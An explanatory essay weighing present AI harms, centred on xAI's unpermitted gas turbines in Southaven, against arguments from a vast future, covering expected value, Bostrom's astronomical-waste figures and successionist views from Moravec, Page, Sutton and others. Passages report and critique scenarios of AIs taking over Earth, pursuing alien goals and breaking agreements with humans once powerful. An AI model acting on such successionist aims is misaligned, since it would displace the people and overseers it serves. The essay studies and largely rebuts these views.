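# Present AI harms and the far future: can energy use, surveillance and harm to users be dismissed for the sake of cosmic value?

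## What are present harms being weighed against?

Artificial intelligence (AI) already causes harm. Data centres pollute the air around them, governments and firms use AI to watch people, and chatbots have harmed some users. Some thinkers weigh these harms against the hope that AI may lead to a future that lasts for millions of years and spreads across many worlds, perhaps with machine minds in place of human ones. They argue that such a future could contain so much value that a small change in its odds outweighs any harm AI does today. Critics answer that the harms are real, that they fall on identifiable people, and that speculation about other galaxies cannot offset them. The dispute is partly about moral philosophy and partly about the politics of the AI industry, as the case of one town in Mississippi shows.

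### A power plant in Southaven

Between August and December 2025, Elon Musk's AI company xAI and a subsidiary installed 27 gas turbines in Southaven, just across the state line from Memphis, Tennessee, and began running them without an air permit, according to a complaint that the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, later filed in federal court. The turbines power Colossus 2, a data centre behind xAI's chatbot Grok. Tens of thousands of people live, worship, study or work nearby, and a far larger share of them are Black than in the country as a whole. *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn’t Harm Our Communities*, a page by Earthjustice, an environmental law group that represents the plaintiffs, puts the plant half a mile from homes and a mile from an elementary school. It says the plant could emit more than 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, along with up to 180 tons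 of fine particles and 19 tons of formaldehyde, which can cause cancer. These figures come from one side of a lawsuit and describe potential emissions, not measured exposure.

Krystal Polk told the Mississippi Free Press in January 2026 that the noise was "excruciating" and the scenery was gone. Angie Davis, whose daughter and granddaughter live next to the turbines, told the same outlet that she doubted anyone would have put them there if the residents had looked able to fight back. Opposition was unanimous at the Southaven public hearing on a permit for permanent turbines. State regulators approved the turbines anyway, Hardiman (2026) reported on 10 March in *Mississippi regulators approve xAI turbines in Southaven*. By June the number of turbines running without a permit had reached 59, according to Meyer (2026), another of the plaintiffs' lawyers, in *Community health is at risk as Trump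 admin defends illegal xAI pollution*.

When SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, bought xAI in February 2026, Musk said the aim was to make "a sentient sun" and to build data centres in space that would fund bases on the Moon, a civilisation on Mars and "ultimately expansion to the Universe" (Gerut, 2026, *Elon Musk’s SpaceX buys xAI in stunning deal valued at $1.25 trillion*). In May, SpaceX filed a prospectus to offer shares to the public, with a mission statement that includes carrying "the light of consciousness to the stars" (Fortune, 2026). The prospectus also lists the lawsuit over the Southaven turbines as a business risk, according to Moneywise.

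Musk addressed those words to the public and to investors, but xAI's motion to dismiss the lawsuit rested on different grounds. The company argued that the NAACP could not sue on its members' behalf, that states are mainly responsible for applying federal air standards, and that the law allowing citizens to sue polluters is unconstitutional, according to Route Fifty's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk’s xAI in Southaven lawsuit* (2026). The court denied the motion on 30 October 2026 and affirmed the NAACP's standing, according to Ireland's *Mississippi Court Rejects SpaceX’s Bid to Toss Out Southaven Turbines Lawsuit* (2026). The case can go ahead, but the court has not yet decided whether xAI broke the law.

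So somebody would have to construct the cosmic defence of the turbines. A defender could tell the residents that the machine next door may begin a civilisation spread across galaxies, and that the noise and smog they live with hardly count by comparison. A good deal would have to be true for that reply to be adequate.

### The sum and its assumptions

The reply relies on expected value, which is calculated by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. Imagine a health service that can afford only one of two programmes. The first is certain to save 10 lives. The second has a one-in-five chance of saving 100 and otherwise saves nobody, so its expected value is 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 0 = 20 lives. The service should choose the second programme if it goes by expected value, even though that programme will probably save no one.

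The same calculation, with invented numbers, gives the defender's case in Southaven. Suppose the pollution will kill 10 people, and running the turbines now rather than later adds one in ten billion to the chance of a future with a trillion extra lives. A trillion divided by ten billion is 100, so the expected gain is 100 lives against a certain loss of 10. The calculation therefore favors running the turbines now, but it relies on a change in probability far too small for anyone to detect.

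Whether the trillion lives belong in the sum at all depends on a prior view about whose well-being counts. On the total view, an outcome is better the more well-being it contains, including that of beings our choices create, and the trillion count in full. On a person-affecting view, an outcome can be better or worse only for those who exist, or will exist whatever we do. People who would never be born lose nothing by it, so the trillion drop out and the 10 deaths remain. (A person-affecting thinker can still dread an AI catastrophe, since it would kill people who are alive now.)

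Others accept the figure of a trillion but still reject the conclusion because they believe in side constraints, which are moral limits on how we may treat people even when breaking them would produce more good. Someone who thinks it is wrong to poison the neighbours without their consent will not change their mind because the benefit is larger.

The sum also troubles many people who like using expected value in ordinary life, because a large enough payoff can make up for any degree of improbability. If the change in the odds falls to one in a trillion and the prize rises to a quadrillion lives, the expected gain climbs from 100 lives to 1,000. Philosophers call it fanaticism to let a tiny probability of an enormous payoff override any certain, moderate good. The example also assumed that haste helps. If haste is as likely to wreck the distant future as to secure it, the 100 lives might be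 a loss rather than a gain, and nobody could say which. This is called cluelessness, which means having no good reason to think that an act's long-run effects are good rather than bad.

All of this is distinct from longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority, and from strong longtermism, the view that long-run effects matter most in our most important decisions. Neither view refers to AI or implies that faster is better. Many longtermists worry chiefly about existential risk, the risk of extinction or of permanently losing most of the future's potential value. That loss could happen without anyone dying, through lock-in, in which institutions or values become fixed and later generations cannot change them. For example, a government could use AI surveillance to make opposition permanently impossible.

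It would also be a present harm with very long-run effects, so present harms can't be neatly separated from the far future and weighed against it. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, argued that researchers who divide AI's problems into "near-term" and "long-term" conflate four separate things: how advanced the AI is, how far off its effects are, how certain they are, and how extreme they are. Quite ordinary systems may have distant effects. Prunkl and Whittlestone ask, for instance, how data-hungry applications will affect privacy norms in the longer term, and whether injustices that today's algorithms perpetuate could become irreversible.

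### Do not matter, are outweighed, or can wait

People who play down present harms may mean that the harms do not matter, that they matter but something outweighs them, or that they matter but working on them is not the best use of additional money or time. Speakers and listeners both conflate these claims. Prunkl and Whittlestone report that some researchers concerned with the long term think their own problems are far more important than any near-term concern. That could be a claim about what may justify a harm, or only about what to work on next.

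The claim that present harms do not matter is the hardest of these claims to defend. It is about harms that do occur, so it cannot be established by air-quality readings, which might show only that a given harm is smaller than residents fear. It needs a moral argument that an injured person's suffering has no weight. The vastness of the future does not provide that argument, because suffering still counts for something even when it is compared with a much larger good.

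Claiming that something outweighs the harms concedes that they count, and requires far more evidence than defenders of the claim usually offer. They need estimates of the harm and of the future's value. They also need a reason to think that running this plant in this way improves the odds of the good future, and by roughly how much. General enthusiasm for AI doesn't provide that. If rival companies would reach the same point a few weeks later, Colossus 2 may contribute almost nothing. Finally, they need the moral premises that future lives count as the total view says (or on some other ground), and that no side constraint forbids imposing the harms on these particular people.

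To assess the claim about the next pound or hour, we have to compare how much good a little more money or effort would do for each problem, given its size, how tractable it is and how many people already work on it. That comparison can guide a donor, but it doesn't give a company permission to pollute. A charity can spend its next £1,000 on AI safety research instead of air filters for Southaven without thinking that asthma is trivial or that xAI is entitled to cause it.

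Some arguments about AI risk have been wasted because people confused which claim was in dispute. The philosopher Nick Bostrom warned that superhuman AI could threaten humanity's existence. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni responded with survey data suggesting that experts did not expect such AI soon, but Bostrom's argument did not depend on its coming soon. In Prunkl and Whittlestone's reading, they actually disagreed about how important and how tractable it was to work on the risk already. Andrew Ng, a machine-learning researcher, made the tractability point openly when he compared worry about advanced AI to worry about overpopulation on Mars, where nobody has yet set foot. His argument is about timing, so it weakens as advanced AI gets nearer.

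### Three groups and one data centre

If the court ordered a six-month shutdown of the turbines while xAI fitted pollution controls, three groups that all talk about AI's long-run importance could react quite differently.

Successionists welcome AI succession, the replacement of humanity by AI as the dominant form of intelligence. Some well-known people in the field hold this view or come close to it. Successionists would judge the order by the sort of minds they expect Colossus 2 to lead to. If they expect conscious and admirable minds, they would think the order delays something better than humanity. If they expect clever machines with no inner life, they could accept the closure of the whole site without regret.

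Accelerationists hold that we should develop AI as fast as possible. The best-known form of this view is effective accelerationism, or e/acc. Accelerationists object to losing the six months, and their reason may be as ordinary as patients waiting for new drugs. They would be just as satisfied with faster permitting or a nuclear reactor as with gas turbines.

A longtermist worried about existential risk might welcome a six-month delay in training at Colossus 2, since it would give safety researchers more time. But any alliance with the data centre's neighbours in Southaven would be coincidental, because the longtermist would be just as alarmed if Colossus 2 ran silently on solar power with every permit in order, which would remove most of what the neighbours complain about.

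The groups overlap, since someone can want successors and also want them quickly, and some people fit none of them well, Musk most obviously. Musk had long feared that humanity might be a bootloader for machine intelligence, meaning the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026) reported that in October Musk suggested that spreading superintelligence beyond Earth could count as humanity's success, while still voicing concern about safety. In an interview released on 1 December, which appears in Chinese in Huxiu's *马斯克最新访谈* (2026), Musk repeated that humans may be only the boot program but sided with "team human" and hoped that superintelligent AI would protect people. The talk of a sentient sun is therefore poor evidence that Musk wants humanity replaced.

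### Harm that AI could avoid

Some harm is unavoidable if AI development is to continue at all, but the rest can be avoided with more money or time. Weighing AI itself against a harm such as smog is therefore nearly always the wrong comparison.

Data centres need electricity, and some pollution is unavoidable as long as power stations burn fuel, but a company can avoid running turbines without a permit. The Memphis Flyer reported that xAI installed as many as 35 unpermitted turbines at Colossus 1, its first Memphis data centre, to get the site running as quickly as possible, and obtained permits for some of them after protests. It seems that xAI could have obtained at least those permits first if it had been willing to wait. According to Earthjustice, the plaintiffs in Southaven want xAI to stop running unpermitted turbines, fit the best available pollution controls and pay a penalty for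 each day of violation. Closing Colossus 2 is not among their main demands. The avoidable part of the harm is therefore being weighed against the price of some equipment and some months of waiting.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the plant does 100 units of harm, and that controls would remove 80 of them but delay AI by three months. The defender has to show that avoiding the delay matters more to the far future than avoiding 80 units of harm matters to the neighbours. Citing the whole value of an AI civilisation doesn't help, because AI arrives with or without the controls. A longtermist who thinks that delay makes AI safer would count the delay as a benefit, leaving nothing to trade off. The remaining 20 units are harder to deal with, because turbines with permits and filters still emit. That harm does raise the questions of what may outweigh it and who has agreed to it.

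Musk has made a broader claim that such harm is unavoidable. The February announcement, as quoted by Telecompetitor, said that AI's demand for electricity could not be met on Earth "without imposing hardship on communities and the environment". This acknowledges the hardship, which is more than many companies do. But it concerns world demand, and does not establish whether these turbines had to run without a permit half a mile from people's homes. The announcement proposed solar-powered data centres in orbit, which give the neighbours no relief for now. Wang (2026) reported for Reuters that SpaceX's own filing warned investors that such data centres depend on unproven technologies and may never be commercially viable.

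The claim also depends on an assumed amount of computing and an assumed deadline. If xAI must have a certain amount of computing by a certain date, the turbines may well be necessary. If it can wait another year or build a smaller machine, more of the harm is avoidable. Anyone who calls a harm unavoidable should therefore say how much AI they are assuming, how soon, and who chose the deadline.

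## Who says AI successors matter more than present people, and why?

Very few people have said outright that AI successors matter more than the people alive today. Several prominent figures have said that machines will take over from humanity and that we should welcome this, or at least not mind. Critics often equate the two claims, but someone can welcome a successor without thinking that it justifies harming people now.

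People who welcome succession seem to be a small minority even within the AI industry. David A. Price called them the "cheerful apocalyptics" in a Wall Street Journal essay. Price had known optimists, who thought it would be easy to keep AI in line with human interests, and "doomers", who wanted a halt. Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully* recounts how Price then met a third sort of person, who asked "what's the big deal, anyway?" According to Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, the essay describes this as a niche position with influential believers. The writer Jasmine Sun formed a similar impression. *Jasmine Sun on what the people building AI really believe* describes a smaller group with "successionist-lite" views, who don't care whether humans or AIs run things, or would even prefer AIs. Sun worries that safety policy will make little progress while prominent people can't agree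 that humans should stay in control.

### Robot children and artificial gods

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, was cheerful about machines replacing people. *Superhumanism*, Charles Platt's 1995 profile of him in Wired magazine, sets out his forecast. By about 2040, robots would do every job at least as well as people. Companies would move some of their operations into space. One of these companies would go out of business, and its abandoned machines would evolve without supervision until they wanted the Earth for their own purposes. Moravec did not think humanity would last long after that, but he expected the takeover to be "swift and painless".

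Platt asked about the rights of people who did not want this kind of progress, and Moravec answered that they would "get used to it". He meant people living through automation, not people dying in the takeover. He added that they should enjoy it, because the wealth would be astronomical, and proposed taxing the robot-run corporations to pay everyone an income for life. So Moravec played down the upheaval by arguing that the people who went through it would come out ahead. This argument appeals to their own interests rather than to cosmic value, and it would fail if no government levied the tax.

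Moravec was less consistent about consent. He told Platt that nobody would have to accept the robots, since people could choose whether to buy one, but he also said that progress "is inflicted on people in the same way that natural evolution is". The second remark seems nearer the truth, because someone who refuses to buy a robot still has to live in an economy transformed by other people's robots. Similarly, a resident of Southaven who never uses Grok still hears the turbines.

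Moravec denied that any of this amounted to extinction. He saw the robots as "a continuation of us" who would end humanity only in the sense that children end their parents' generation. He also thought they could survive disasters that people couldn't, such as a large meteor or an unstable sun, and that their lives would be more interesting than "the same old human soap opera". Surviving such disasters is a good reason to have robots somewhere else as well, but not a reason for them to take the Earth.

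In *The Artilect War*, Hugo de Garis, who was then directing an artificial-brain project at Xiamen University in China, predicted that humanity would split over whether to build "artilects", godlike machines with minds far beyond ours. "Cosmists" would want to build them, "Terrans" would want to stop them, and "Cyborgs" would want to become artilects themselves. The Cosmists' chief argument is that human preoccupations "seem pathetic" beside the scale of the universe, because humans live about 80 years and the universe is billions of years old, with a trillion trillion stars. Cosmists would see humanity as a stepping stone to a higher form of being.

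The paper puts a number on how much higher. A human brain has about 10¹¹ neurons, each with about 10⁴ connections, and each connection signals at most about 10 times a second, which gives 10¹⁶ bits a second. De Garis supposed that a handheld machine could store one bit on each atom and switch it in a quadrillionth of a second, which gives roughly 10⁴⁰. The machine would therefore be 10²⁴ times faster than a brain, or a trillion trillion times. (He expected storage of one bit per atom by about 2020, and it did not arrive.)

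This ratio compares processing speeds. A Cosmist who concludes that one artilect is worth a trillion trillion people is also assuming that moral worth rises in proportion to processing speed, and the paper has no argument for that. We don't believe this about people. For example, we don't think a quick thinker has a better claim than a slow one to a place in a lifeboat.

De Garis had reservations about the Cosmists' side too. He described himself as highly ambivalent, forecast a war between Cosmists and Terrans that would kill billions, and feared for his grandchildren. When he asked his audiences whether humanity should build artilects despite the risk that they would wipe us out, usually between 40 and 60 per cent voted in favour. These audiences had chosen to attend a talk on the subject, so we can infer little from their votes about what other people think.

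### Page, Musk and the worthy successor

Larry Page, the co-founder of Google, is the best-known person reported to have called a preference for humans a prejudice. In *Life 3.0*, which Price's essay quotes, the physicist Max Tegmark recalls Page arguing passionately that digital life is "the natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution and that restraining digital minds would be wrong. Garrison Lovely wrote in *Can Humanity Survive AI?* that Page had reportedly dismissed efforts to prevent extinction by AI and protect human consciousness as "speciesist" and "sentimental nonsense".

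Musk told the story again in the interview of 1 December 2026. According to Huxiu, Musk said at his birthday party in the Napa Valley that the future must still contain humans and not only machine consciousness. Page called him a speciesist, and Musk asked which team Page was on. Musk says this quarrel led him to found OpenAI as a counterweight to Google. He is not a neutral witness, because he went on to compete with Google, but Tegmark's account supports his. If both accounts are right, Page not only predicted that AI would succeed humans but also held that this would be good and that resisting it would be wrong.

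Musk has mostly predicted that AI will overtake humans. In August 2014 he tweeted that he hoped humans were "not just the biological boot loader" for digital superintelligence, according to Arena's *The Silicon Man*. *Elon Musk Melts Down Over Perfectly Normal Questions in Wild New Interview* (Novak, 2026) reports that by July 2026 he was telling The Economist that AI would exceed human intelligence within five years and that humans would no longer be in charge within ten. The October post that recast the bootloader role as a possible success came after that interview and before one with the biographer Walter Isaacson, broadcast on 20 October. Musk told Isaacson that lasting human control was not feasible as a matter of engineering, and that a superintelligence might treat us as we treat chimpanzees in a nature reserve, watching from a distance (reported in Chinese by Huxiu).

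Yet in December Musk also said that humans should remain as a last backstop for digital intelligence, because nobody yet knows how robust it is. His model for machines that protect people was Iain M. Banks's Culture novels. He scorned "extinctionists", giving the example of an activist who thinks the Earth would be better with no people on it. That activist doesn't want anyone to replace us, whereas Page did, so Musk's scorn does not quite apply to the view he quarrelled with Page about.

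Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, focuses on what would make an AI a "worthy successor", meaning one so far beyond us that we would want it to take our place. He asks guests on his podcast how to define and build such an AI, and he organised an invitation-only symposium on the idea at the New York Academy of Sciences. When Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, told the meeting that AI should remain a tool for human flourishing, Faggella replied that most people in the room disagreed. One advantage of Faggella's position over Page's, as reported, is that it sets a standard a successor might fail to meet, so someone who holds it has a reason to oppose an AI that is merely powerful.

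### What they say about people AI is harming now

These speakers hardly mention the harms at issue in Southaven. Moravec talked about unemployment, and de Garis about a future war. Page's reported remarks were about digital minds that did not yet exist. Sutton doesn't mention power stations, surveillance or chatbot users in his case for succession, which comes next. Among them, only Musk has directly addressed AI's demand for energy, in the February announcement.

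Platt's profile does mention pollution, as a cost that companies would like to escape. Robots would move their factories to the asteroid belt partly because no rules on pollution, noise or safety would apply there. This would hurt no neighbours, since nobody lives there. But the plan assumes that companies will go wherever regulation is weakest, and until the asteroids are available, that will be somewhere people live.

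It would therefore be unfair to say that successionists as a group dismiss present harms. Most of them have not discussed those harms, and silence is weak evidence of a moral view. A critic can fairly say that successionism supplies a premise others could use to dismiss present harms. Whether the premise would justify dismissing them depends on the arguments for welcoming succession. The computer scientist Richard Sutton has given the most explicit one.

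### Sutton's argument from inevitability

Sutton is a founder of reinforcement learning, the method by which a machine learns from rewards through trial and error, and won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. Dwarkesh Patel, in *Richard Sutton*, a podcast interview, asked about succession, and Sutton gave a four-part argument. In slightly tidied form, it runs:

1. No government or organisation gives humanity a single dominant point of view, and there is no consensus about how to run the world.
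2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at human-level intelligence, and will go on to superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around inevitably gain resources and power.

Sutton concludes that succession "to AI or to AI-enabled, augmented humans" is inevitable.

The third premise is stronger than it looks, because it requires only that one group somewhere carry on. The first premise, which is meant to ensure that nobody can stop that group, is weaker. Governments that disagree about how to run the world can still agree to restrict one technology. Cold War rivals signed the treaty that phased out the chemicals destroying the ozone layer. AI may well be harder to restrict, since the rewards for defecting are much larger, but Sutton would need to argue that separately, because a lack of consensus about everything else doesn't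 establish it.

The fourth premise has a similar gap. Among humans, power goes to people with money, armies or votes at least as often as to the most intelligent. The premise is much more plausible when the difference in intelligence is as large as that between people and chimpanzees, which is presumably why Musk chose that comparison. Even then, the conclusion allows for either AI or augmented humans to end up in charge. If augmented humans do, AI has not replaced humanity in the sense that successionists hope for and most other people fear.

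Even if all four premises are true, it doesn't follow that anyone should help bring about succession. Death is inevitable, but we don't conclude that doctors should speed it up. If succession will happen whatever we do, our help is unnecessary, though we can affect when it happens and what kind of successor we get. Sutton accepts that the outcome could be bad or good. Patel pressed the point with the example of Russia under the tsar, where someone who wanted change in the early 1900s would have been wise to ask what kind of change the Bolsheviks intended before joining them.

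The claim that succession is inevitable weakens the cosmic defence of the Southaven turbines, which depends on the turbines making the good future more likely. If succession is certain with or without Colossus 2, the turbines add nothing to its probability, however many lives that future would hold. A defender could instead argue that an earlier succession is better than a later one, or that xAI would produce a better successor than its rivals, but Sutton's four premises support neither argument.

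Musk has used inevitability to support something like the second of these. He told Isaacson that no individual can halt the global race, so he can only watch or take part, and taking part might give him a way to correct AI's course. This is a better argument than saying that the race will happen anyway, because it includes something that his participation could change. But every competitor can say the same, and each new entrant gives the others a reason to hurry. Whether Musk's participation helps depends on how much influence xAI gains compared with how much it speeds up the race.

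Sutton also offers reasons to be glad about AI successors. He wants us to step aside from being human and "take the point of view of the universe". From that viewpoint he sees four great stages, in which dust formed stars, stars made planets, planets gave rise to life, and life now gives rise to designed beings. He says we understand how designed things work, whereas we can make children without understanding how they work. He thinks we should be proud of bringing about the transition. Patel was less sure that we understand AI, and worried about so much power passing so quickly to entities we don't fully understand.

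A sequence of stages does not create a duty to bring about the next one. Stars also burn out, but that doesn't give us a duty to speed up the process. To establish such a duty, Sutton would need to show that the later stages are better than the earlier ones, and then our reason to bring them about would be that they are better, not that they are next in the trend. The physicist Guillaume Verdon's thermodynamic case for accelerationism has the same problem.

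Sutton doesn't go so far as to claim such a duty in his interview with Patel, though Lovely quotes a blunter statement of his, that AI "could displace us from existence" and that "we should not resist succession". Sutton told Patel that we can choose whether to regard AIs as our offspring or as alien. He advised people to work on their own local goals instead of trying to control the universe, and thought it very important that change should be "voluntary rather than imposed on people". By those principles, he has more reason to side with the residents who spoke against the turbines at the Southaven hearing than with xAI, because the residents had a local goal and the change they got was not voluntary.

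### Would the successors be worth more than we are?

Even if inevitability gives us no reason to help, succession might still be worth wanting because the successors would have better lives than ours, or more lives. That requires them to be conscious, meaning that there is something it is like to be them, as there is something it is like to have a toothache. Martin Rees, a cosmologist and former president of the Royal Society, makes this a condition in *Martin Rees*, an interview with Faggella whose title sums up Rees's view that if the machines are conscious, "we should step aside".

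We have no agreed way to find out whether an AI is conscious. Moravec imagined a household robot that would claim to be conscious and have our best interests at heart, because its makers had programmed it that way, and he asked how anyone could prove that it was not conscious. But if the makers would have programmed the claim whether or not the robot was conscious, the claim is not evidence that it is. The same problem affects systems trained on human writing, because that writing is full of people describing their inner lives. Humanity might therefore step aside for a civilisation that eloquently describes experiences it does not have.

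How much this matters depends on how much well-being is at stake. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a machine civilisation would contain ten times as much well-being as a human one if the machines were conscious, and none if they weren't. At a 5 per cent chance of consciousness, its expected value is 0.05 × 10, or half that of the human future. At 20 per cent, it is twice that of the human future. A large enough machine civilisation would have the higher expected value at any probability above zero, so the worry about fanaticism applies here too. The calculation also assumes that well-being is always positive, but conscious machines could suffer, and in a large civilisation that could be very bad.

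The comparison also assumes that we must choose between people and machines. If conscious machines could fill other galaxies with good lives, the total view would give us a reason to let some of them do so. But the Earth is a tiny part of what they could use, so clearing it of people would add almost nothing to the total. Even if machine lives are valuable, a successionist who wants machines to replace humanity, rather than join it, therefore needs a reason why the two could not coexist.

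Some successionists would say that a universe full of superior minds is better whether or not anyone benefits. Sutton's phrase about the universe's point of view suggests something like this. The usual objection is that a universe has no point of view, and that things matter only to beings that can enjoy them or be hurt by them, such as people and animals. A successionist could accept this and reply that things would matter to the successors too. That is a good reply, but it works only if the successors are conscious, so it depends on the question Rees raised. The alternative is to hold that knowledge or complexity is good even when no one is there to value it. Some philosophers hold this view, but it is a controversial basis for asking eight billion people to make way for successors.

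Page's charge of speciesism challenges the value we place on ourselves. The word originally referred to our treatment of animals. A speciesist gives a pig's pain less weight than an equal human pain just because the pig is not human, and critics compare this with racism. If a machine could feel pain, ignoring that pain because the machine was made of silicon would be the same sort of mistake. If this is what Page meant, he was right on this point.

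But people can want humanity to continue without ignoring a machine's pain. Someone can give animals' interests full weight, and stop eating them, without thinking that humans should die out so that more animals can live. A moral view that forbids discounting anyone's interests should also count those of the people whom succession would displace, including their interest in staying alive. A takeover that killed them would still be a killing, however intelligent the successors were.

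Many people would go further and say that some partiality towards one's own kind is legitimate. Parents save for their own children's education without believing that other children matter less, and a family may keep its house even if a more deserving family would like it. People have used partiality to excuse cruelty to outsiders, so it could not justify mistreating conscious machines, but it may justify declining to be replaced by them.

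Moravec and Sutton both compare AIs with children, which is meant to make us feel this partiality towards the machines. The comparison leaves out that children take over because their parents grow old and die, whereas in Moravec's forecast the machines take the Earth while people are still living on it. A "swift and painless" end would spare those people suffering but still take away the rest of their lives and everything they were in the middle of doing. Patel added that kinship is little reassurance anyway, since the Nazis were human and we would not have been content to hand them the future for that reason.

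### Whether the successors would want what we value

Moravec expected the machines to keep many human priorities, because they would develop from our initial programming as a child develops from its parents' DNA. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, think this very unlikely. They argue that a mind's capabilities and values are independent, and that most things a mind could want do not involve happy, healthy people. In their view, training an AI to be helpful would not guarantee that it shared our priorities. In a passage that Arc quotes, they compare this with human diet. Our ancestors mostly ate healthily in the environment they evolved in, but their descendants, given the means, invented foods that evolution never selected them to want. An AI that was helpful in training might likewise turn out to want something "weird and surprising" once it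 could get it.

If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, machines would rarely carry our science and art to the stars, as the usual picture of succession has it. That is a serious problem for Moravec and Faggella, who both want successors of a particular kind, but less of a problem for someone who cares only about the total amount of well-being. An AI with goals that we would find pointless might still enjoy pursuing them. Yudkowsky and Soares's point about people does not rule that out, so a successionist can still argue that the happiness of alien minds would count. But that argument needs evidence that such minds would be happy, and there is even less evidence for that than for their being conscious.

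*A case against successionism for galaxy brain Gavin*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, addresses an imagined reader who would accept the destruction of human civilisation by AI as the next step in evolution. The essay points out that destroying a civilisation takes much less than running one. Humans have had the means to destroy theirs for decades, and using them would not have shown that our successors were excellent. A superintelligent AI might likewise be good enough at destruction to remove us but lack whatever it needed to flourish alone. That would end the progress that successionists care about.

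I find this the most useful of the objections for a successionist to think about, because it requires no fondness for humans.

### Replacement, merger and handover

Writers disagree about what "successionism" means. Sigal Samuel, a journalist at Vox, says AI successionists think AI is our rightful heir. They believe AIs could become our moral superiors, so it is wrong to keep them down or even to align them with human values, and we should hand over the world to them even if we go extinct. The philosopher Émile P. Torres (2026) argued in October, in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, that this definition is too narrow. Torres says many in Silicon Valley reject autonomous AI successors but want our species replaced by humans who have merged with machines or uploaded their minds to computers.

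Torres cites as an example Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who has argued that people must merge with machines to survive superintelligence and has signed up with a company that hopes to digitise customers' brains. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has written that digital human minds might one day help humanity transcend its physical limits. Torres calls the wider outlook pro-extinctionist and ties it to TESCREAL, Torres's name for a group of ideologies said to dominate Silicon Valley. Truthdig's earlier *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman* distinguishes people who want our species replaced, Page among them, from philosophical pessimists and radical environmentalists who want it to go extinct without a successor.

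The objection to the label is fair, since reporters who look only for people cheering on autonomous AI will miss those who expect ordinary humans to become obsolete by another route. But "pro-extinctionist" is too broad. Torres distinguishes a coexistence view, on which posthumans would live alongside us, from a replacement view, on which they would take our place, and concedes that Amodei would probably never say publicly that our species should die out. The case for applying the term to people like Amodei rests on Torres's forecast that posthumans would find us useless and in the way, so we would not last long. That forecast may be correct, and it would be a strong reason to oppose creating posthumans, but it does not show that people who hope for coexistence want us to die.

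Torres's forecast does bear on a milder proposal, that humans should deliberately hand control, on agreed terms, to AIs that pursue the good. An essay from Forethought, a research group, defends such a handoff against the worry that the result would be alien to human values. It argues that the future is likely to fall far short of what it could be anyway, so a handoff only has to beat that alternative. It adds that human values will shift dramatically over long periods whoever is in charge, and that on many philosophical views, what is objectively valuable is what we would want after ideal reflection.

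The second answer is insufficient. Our descendants' values will certainly differ from ours, but they will change through the choices and arguments of people who live with the results and can reverse some of their mistakes. A handoff to AI might be irreversible. If so, it risks locking in the AIs' values, and their understanding of what is good would have to be right, or at least correctable, from the start.

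Forethought's essay also suggests a compromise in which present human values govern our own region of space, while AIs use distant regions to produce as much value as possible. Successionists would get nearly everything they want, since nearly all of space is distant. Humans would keep their home and still set the rules there, including those on air quality in Mississippi. Torres would doubt that the AIs would honour the bargain once they had the power to break it, and the proposal does depend on somebody being able to enforce it. But it is hard to fault as a statement of what a believer in cosmic value has reason to want.

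## How does the arithmetic of a vast future work?

Most of the numbers in the argument from a vast future go back to a short paper, *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003). Bostrom estimated how many people could live around other stars and how many possible lives we lose for every second we delay in reaching them. He concluded that anyone who accepts the numbers should care far more about safety than about speed, even though they look like an overwhelming case for haste.

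### Lives lost per second

The estimate starts with the Virgo Supercluster, the collection of galaxies that includes our own, which Bostrom took to contain about 10¹³ stars, or ten trillion. He supposed that an advanced civilisation could surround each star with computers performing 10⁴² operations a second, and that running one human mind takes about 10¹⁷ operations a second. The number of minds that could run at once is therefore

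10¹³ × 10⁴² ÷ 10¹⁷ = 10³⁸.

If each mind lives for about a century, every century of delay in settling the supercluster means 10³⁸ fewer lives. A century has about three billion seconds, so each second of delay means roughly 10²⁹ fewer lives.

Those minds would be software. For readers who doubt that software can have experiences, Bostrom gave a second estimate, which assumes 10¹⁰ biological humans around an average star. That makes 10²³ people at any one time. Over 10¹³ potential lives would be lost each second, more than a thousand times the present population of the Earth. He added that the exact numbers matter less than their huge size. This is fair for errors in the number of stars, since a count a million times too high would still leave ten million lives lost a second. But if civilisation never settles other stars, the figure falls to zero.

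A later version of the argument assumes neither space travel nor digital minds, so rejecting the idea of settling other galaxies isn't enough to refute it. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom supposed that a billion people live on Earth at any time for another billion years. If each person lives for a century, that is 10¹⁶ lives. Reducing existential risk by one millionth of one percentage point, or 10⁻⁸, is then worth 10⁸ (a hundred million) lives in expectation.

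### Ten million years for one percentage point

Bostrom rejected the conclusion that utilitarians, who think we should do whatever produces the most well-being, should want the fastest possible technological progress. That conclusion seems to follow if a second's delay means ten trillion fewer lives, but extinction would eliminate the whole future, while delay would eliminate only a very small part of it. Galaxies last for billions of years, and the delays we could realistically cause last for years or decades.

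Suppose the usable future lasts a billion years and its value is spread evenly over that time. A one-year delay then loses a billionth of the total value. Raising the chance of having that future by one percentage point is worth a hundredth of the total, as much as a 10-million-year delay would lose. Since galaxies last longer than a billion years, Bostrom put the acceptable delay for such a gain at "over 10 million years". He wrote that a utilitarian's "priority number one, two, three and four" should be to reduce existential risk.

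An accelerationist who borrows Bostrom's figures for the loss from delay should also accept this half of the calculation. The imagined pollution controls in Southaven, which delay AI by three months, would lose a quarter of a billionth of the future. If those three months raise the chance of a good outcome by just one in a billion, perhaps because safety researchers find one more fault, the gain is four times the loss. On these figures, the delay a safeguard causes is very little reason to refuse it.

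However, a quarter of a billionth of an enormous number is still enormous. Even on the biological estimate, a three-month delay loses more than 10²⁰ potential lives. If the delay had no effect on existential risk, a strict utilitarian would have to put those lives ahead of the neighbours' health. The utilitarian can favour the neighbours only because three months probably has some effect on the risk, and even a minute improvement in safety outweighs the lost time. That reason would no longer hold if delay made AI more dangerous.

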